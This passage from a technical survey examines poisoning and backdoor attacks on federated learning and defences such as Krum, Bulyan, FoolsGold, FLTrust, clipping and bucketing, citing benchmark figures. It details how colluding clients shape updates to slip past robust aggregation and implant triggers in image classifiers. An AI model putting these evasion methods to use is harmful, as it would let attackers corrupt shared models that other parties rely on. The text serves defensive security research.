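An attack designed for Krum can also work against Bulyan without changes. Fang and colleagues' attack moves every parameter by the same small step in the wrong direction. They tested it on logistic regression on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. It raised Bulyan's error rate from 0.14 to 0.36 with partial knowledge and to 0.38 with full knowledge, compared with 0.72 and 0.80 under Krum. Bulyan therefore prevented more than half of the damage, but the attacker had not searched for the largest step that Bulyan would accept.

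### A backdoor within the permitted range

For a backdoor, Baruch and colleagues use the range of z standard deviations as a limit and search inside it for parameters that do what the attacker wants. In each round the attacker starts from the estimated honest mean and trains on images that carry the backdoor. The training minimises

α · (error on the backdoor images) + (1 − α) · (distance from the original parameters),

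where the distance in each coordinate is measured in units of z standard deviations. A parameter on which honest clients disagree widely can thus move farther at the same cost. The attacker then cuts off any change that still exceeds z standard deviations, and all its clients send the result.

The backdoor in the table was a bright five-by-five-pixel square in the top left corner of an image, meant to make the model assign the image to class 0. Baruch and colleagues set both z and α to 0.2. This is far below the limits calculated above, so the copies would pass Bulyan's first stage easily. Under Bulyan, the CIFAR-10 model misclassified 84.3% of marked images as class 0, and its accuracy on ordinary images was 51.9%. Baruch and colleagues think that accuracy would probably not raise suspicion when training for a new task, since the expected accuracy would be unknown. On MNIST, the backdoor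 worked on 99.9% of marked images and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point.

To backdoor a single image, the attacker chose a training image and a wrong label for it, without adding a mark to the image. The model gave that label more than 95% of the time during training. With Bulyan, ordinary accuracy was 54.2% on CIFAR-10 and 95.3% on MNIST.

Plain averaging resisted the square backdoor on CIFAR-10, but its advantage depended on the shift being small. When Baruch and colleagues raised z to 1 and α to 0.5 on MNIST, the backdoor worked on every marked image under plain averaging, while accuracy on unmarked images stayed at 95.6%.

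## What limits the attack in practice

Colluders do best when several of them take part in the same round, honest updates vary enough for malicious ones to fit among them, and the server can only compare updates with one another. Most countermeasures remove one of these advantages. The displacement estimates in this section again come from the idealised model, not from published findings.

### Looking for copies

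Near-identical updates help colluders win Krum's selection, but a defence can also detect the similarity. FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh introduced in 2020, gives less weight to clients whose accumulated updates point in nearly the same direction. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 17 defences, the server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and measures the angle between every two clients' sums, using influential parameters in the model's last layer.

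A server can counter collusion by penalising clients whose updates, summed over the rounds, point in similar directions, but this relies on non-i.i.d. data. Honest clients with different data push the model in different directions, so only the colluders look alike. With i.i.d. data, the noise in honest clients' updates averages out over the rounds and their sums all point along the true gradient, so the server penalises them as well.

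Colluders can respond by scattering their copies, as Fang and colleagues' attack already does within a small distance ε. But such a small scatter hardly changes the angle between two copies. If it is freshly random in each round, it also averages out of the sums, so the attacker has to give each client a lasting offset. Large offsets cost the attacker room under Krum. If each copy has an offset of length ε in an unrelated direction, the displacement limit becomes

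δ² < (s² − ε²) · (n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1).

With 20 malicious clients out of 100 and a negligible true gradient, offsets of 0.8s reduce the cosine similarity between two malicious copies to about 0.5, but they also lower the limit on the shared shift from 1.28s to 0.77s. A server that ran both checks would therefore constrain an untargeted attack, though a backdoor may need only a shift smaller than 0.77s.

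FoolsGold's test results are uneven. Zhang and colleagues measured its average accuracy under untargeted attacks on non-i.i.d. MNIST at 81.1%, against 45.5% for Krum, when clients reported after a single local training step. When clients trained for longer before reporting, FoolsGold fell to 41.5%, slightly below Krum. In the tests with backdoors and mislabelled training data, its average accuracy on ordinary MNIST images was 49.9%, compared with 89.6% for plain averaging.

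### Testing updates on held-out data

A server with its own labelled data doesn't have to rely on comparing clients. Fang and colleagues adapted two older defences against poisoned training data. For each client's model, the server runs its aggregation rule with and without that model and tests both results on a validation set. It then removes the f models whose inclusion raises the error rate most and aggregates the rest. Another version uses the loss, which also reflects how confident the model is in its answers. A combined version removes every model that either test would remove.

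The test of these defenses used logistic regression on MNIST, with 100 validation examples and 20 malicious clients out of 100. Krum's error was 0.14 without an attack and 0.72 under the partial-knowledge attack. Rejection by error rate lowered the error under attack to 0.62, rejection by loss to 0.58, and both together to 0.48. Rejection by loss worked far better with trimmed mean. Under the attack designed for trimmed mean, it lowered the error from 0.23 to 0.12, the same as without an attack.

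The test probably misses the copies because, when the server leaves one out, Krum can select another that is almost the same, and the result hardly changes. Leaving out an honest model also changes little. Under trimmed mean, each client's values can shift the average, so the test can measure the effect of leaving a client out.

Rejection can also increase the error by removing honest models. When the attack designed for Krum was used against trimmed mean, adding rejection by loss raised the error from 0.15 to 0.18. Fang and colleagues also concede that their defences slow the model's adaptation to new data, since the server may mistake such data for an attack.

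FLTrust (2021) evaluates each update separately, so colluders gain nothing by sending matching updates. The server trains on a small clean dataset and compares every client's update with its own. It gives no weight to updates that point away from its own, and rescales the others to the length of its own before averaging them. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, FLTrust had the highest average accuracy under untargeted attacks on both datasets, but the server's data had the same distribution as the clients'. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) object in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that a server cannot always hold such data, because they may resemble the clients' private data.

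### Leaving less room among honest updates

Krum's displacement limit is proportional to the honest spread s, so anything that makes honest updates more alike leaves colluders less room. One way is for clients to send momentum, a running average of their gradients:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ.

This multiplies the noise variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β) if the true gradient changes slowly and the noise is independent from round to round. With β = 0.9, the spread falls to about 0.23s and the limit shrinks by a factor of more than four.

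Karimireddy, He and Jaggi combined momentum with centred clipping in 2021. The server takes the previous round's output as a centre, pulls any update farther than τ from it back to that distance, and averages the results. The f colluders can then move the average by at most f · τ/n, however closely they coordinate. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method uses past rounds in response to attacks such as *A Little Is Enough*, whose small shifts add up over time.

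In bucketing, which the same three researchers proposed in 2022, the server shuffles the updates, averages them in buckets of b clients, and applies its usual rule to the averages. Averages of b honest updates have a spread of s/√b, and most of the attacker's copies are mixed with honest updates, so they are no longer identical. But one malicious client contaminates a whole bucket, so Krum needs more than 2f + 2 buckets instead of more than 2f + 2 clients. The gain is also modest when data are i.i.d. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 and buckets of two, the attacker can still push the output by roughly 1.1s, compared with 1.28s without buckets, because the half-malicious averages remain closer to one another than the honest ones are.

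Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, limits the attack further. The server replaces every update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself, and then runs Krum on these averages. If the copies lie farther than s from the honest mean, every honest update is averaged with all the other honest updates and no copies. The honest averages are then identical, so Krum selects one of them. If the copies lie within s, they enter every average but make up only f of the n − f updates in it. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, they can therefore shift the output by at most about a quarter of s.

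The proven guarantee is less impressive. Chen and colleagues cite a result that mixing turns a rule with robustness coefficient κ into one whose coefficient is at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), where f of the n clients are malicious. For Krum, this improves on the original bound only if fewer than about a tenth of the clients are malicious. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the bound rises from 8 to 18, although the actual coefficients may be lower.

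None of these methods removes lasting differences between the clients' data. Let G² be the largest average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any rule with the robustness property, there are learning problems on which the squared length of the gradient stays at or above f · G²/(n − 2f), however long training continues. This bound is a third of G² when 20 of 100 clients are malicious.

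Attackers have also adapted. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) report breaking centred clipping, with and without bucketing, by pushing against an honest gradient while keeping the malicious update too short for the server to clip. They also attack a rule that averages the n − f momentum vectors lying closest together. As in the attack on Krum, but with less room to deviate, the colluders send f identical vectors and move them towards the honest ones until they are no farther from those than the honest vectors are from one another.

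### Using more updates, or comparing outputs

Multi-Krum dilutes the malicious copies by averaging m updates. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 and m = 80, the copies can make up a quarter of the averaged updates, so a displacement of 1.28s moves the output by only 0.32s. Bareilles and colleagues prove a worst-case bound of about 2.1s for this case, compared with 2.8s for Krum. Their bound does not improve on Krum's until the server averages about half the updates, so a smaller m gives no better guarantee than Krum. They also show that Krum's worst-case error is close to s even with one malicious client among 100.

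Dilution helps less against backdoors. Subramanian and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 99% of the time under Multi-Krum without needing to move the model far.

In *LIBRA*, Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026) run Krum and Bulyan on distances between "fingerprints" of the clients' models instead of distances between their parameters. To make a fingerprint, each client generates random inputs for every class, adjusts them until its own model strongly assigns them to that class, and records the model's average outputs. For ten classes, a fingerprint has 100 numbers, while the largest model they tested has 4.9 million parameters. The server uses the parameters only to aggregate the selected updates. They also end Bulyan's first stage two picks early, so that every pick meets the condition that Krum's proof requires.

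Four backdoor and mislabelling attacks, tested on three combinations of model and dataset, worked against plain averaging in 11 cases. The new versions of Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan kept the attack's success rate below 40% in all 11, as did ordinary Krum and Multi-Krum. Ordinary Bulyan failed to do so in one case, where the attack's success rate was 52.8%, compared with 10.2% against the new version. Replacing the distance also raised Krum's accuracy on ordinary images by a median of 4.2 percentage points.

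These results come from tests with i.i.d. data and attackers who did not adapt to the defence. Since clients compute their own fingerprints, colluders could all submit the fingerprint of an honestly trained model alongside any update. The new version of Krum would adopt the selected update without measuring its distance from the others, so the displacement limit would no longer apply. Even an attacker who computes the fingerprint honestly could make small parameter changes in millions of directions that leave the fingerprint almost unchanged. Tijani and colleagues mention both attacks and leave them to future work.

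### Misjudging the number of colluders

Krum and Bulyan need the number of malicious clients, f, which the server has to guess. Chen and colleagues prove that if the guess, f̂, is too low, a rule that is robust to f̂ malicious clients can have unbounded error. If f̂ is too high, the best achievable bound on the squared error grows in proportion to f̂/(n − f − f̂), where n is the total number of clients. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, guessing 40 instead of 20 triples this ratio.

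One experiment used trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, four of which sent random noise. With nearly i.i.d. data, accuracy was 75.8% when the server's estimate of the number of malicious clients was four, 25.7% when it was three, and 74.0% when it was seven. Overestimating therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, but it did more harm when the clients' data differed widely. With such data and no malicious clients, an estimate of seven lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 43.4%.

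Krum was not part of the experiment, but a high guess of the number of malicious clients also lets colluders deviate further under Krum, because each copy's score then includes fewer honest neighbours. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the limit rises from 1.28s to 1.49s if the server guesses 48, the most that Krum allows.

Random client selection makes the guess harder because the number of colluders varies from round to round. Tijani and colleagues avoided this by including exactly two malicious clients among the ten clients in each round, drawn from a population of 100 with 25 malicious clients. With a random draw, 48% of rounds would have contained more than two malicious clients and 21% at least four, which is more than Krum can tolerate among ten.

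### Krum and Bulyan in a current benchmark

Earlier comparisons often covered only one kind of attack. Li, Ngai and Voigt's 2023 experimental study, for example, left out poisoned training data. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds, with i.i.d. and non-i.i.d. data. The table gives percentages averaged over the attacks and settings. The targeted attacks are backdoors and mislabelled training data.

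| Aggregation rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Success of targeted attacks, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 27.8 | 11.3 |
| Median of each coordinate | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
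| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5 | 41.1 | 81.2 | 63.1 |

Under untargeted attacks, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan did worse than plain averaging on MNIST and only somewhat better on CIFAR-10. Part of the reason is that some runs had 24 malicious clients out of 50, one more than Krum's proof allows and more than twice Bulyan's limit of 11. The other runs had four out of 20, which both rules allow. Neither setup tested bucketing fairly, because even with buckets of two, 20 clients make only ten buckets, and four malicious clients require at least 11.

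Most of the targeted attacks in the benchmark are not designed to get their updates selected by Krum, and some enlarge their updates, which makes them easy to reject. Their low success under Krum therefore does not necessarily contradict the backdoor results of Baruch and colleagues and of Subramanian and colleagues, who reached 95% and 100% on CIFAR-10. The benchmark results show that Krum and Bulyan stop backdoor attackers who ignore the aggregation rule.

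The averages also understate the effect of *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR-10, where the attack did almost no damage. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the formula for z, which gives values that are too small. With four malicious clients out of 20, the formula gives about 0.16, while Baruch and colleagues had used 1.

### How many colluders meet in one round

Researchers disagree about what share of clients to assume is malicious. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks took effect once more than 10–15% of clients were malicious, and they argue that an attacker can reach that share by registering fake devices. Lachnit and Karame also note, in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025), that federated learning lacks a mechanism for authorizing clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues take the other side in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), which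 evaluates attacks on production systems. Zhang and colleagues criticise it for considering only small numbers of malicious clients, but such numbers may be realistic for a service with millions of users.

Suppose a server picks 50 phones per round from a million, and an attacker controls 1,000 of them. About one round in 20 includes a malicious phone, and only one in about 840 includes two or more, the minimum for copies to support one another. To make up a fifth of a typical round, the attacker would need 200,000 phones. Breaking into that many real devices is hard, but simulating them may not be. The difficulty of the attack therefore depends largely on whether the operator can tell real devices from fake ones. When a few dozen hospitals or firms train a model together, a handful of compromised members makes up 10–15% of the group.

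Sampling does much less to stop a lone attacker with a backdoor. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues and by Subramanian and colleagues, one malicious client per round was enough under Krum. An attacker who is sampled only once in 20 rounds also needs the backdoor to survive the rounds in between, when honest clients keep training the model.

How long the backdoor survives depends partly on the honest clients' training settings. Lachnit and Karame reviewed 15 prominent papers and found that researchers had mostly chosen these settings ad hoc. In the original tests of A3FL, a strong recent backdoor attack, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. Lachnit and Karame measured how long after the attack ended the backdoor still worked on more than half of the triggered inputs. Keeping the learning rate constant shortened this time by up to 79%. Carefully tuned settings,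 with no other defence, shortened it by 98.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. They conclude that some attacks are weaker than they appear and that FoolsGold and Bulyan work better than researchers commonly report. However, the attacks they describe focus on the trigger and the training data rather than on winning Krum's selection.
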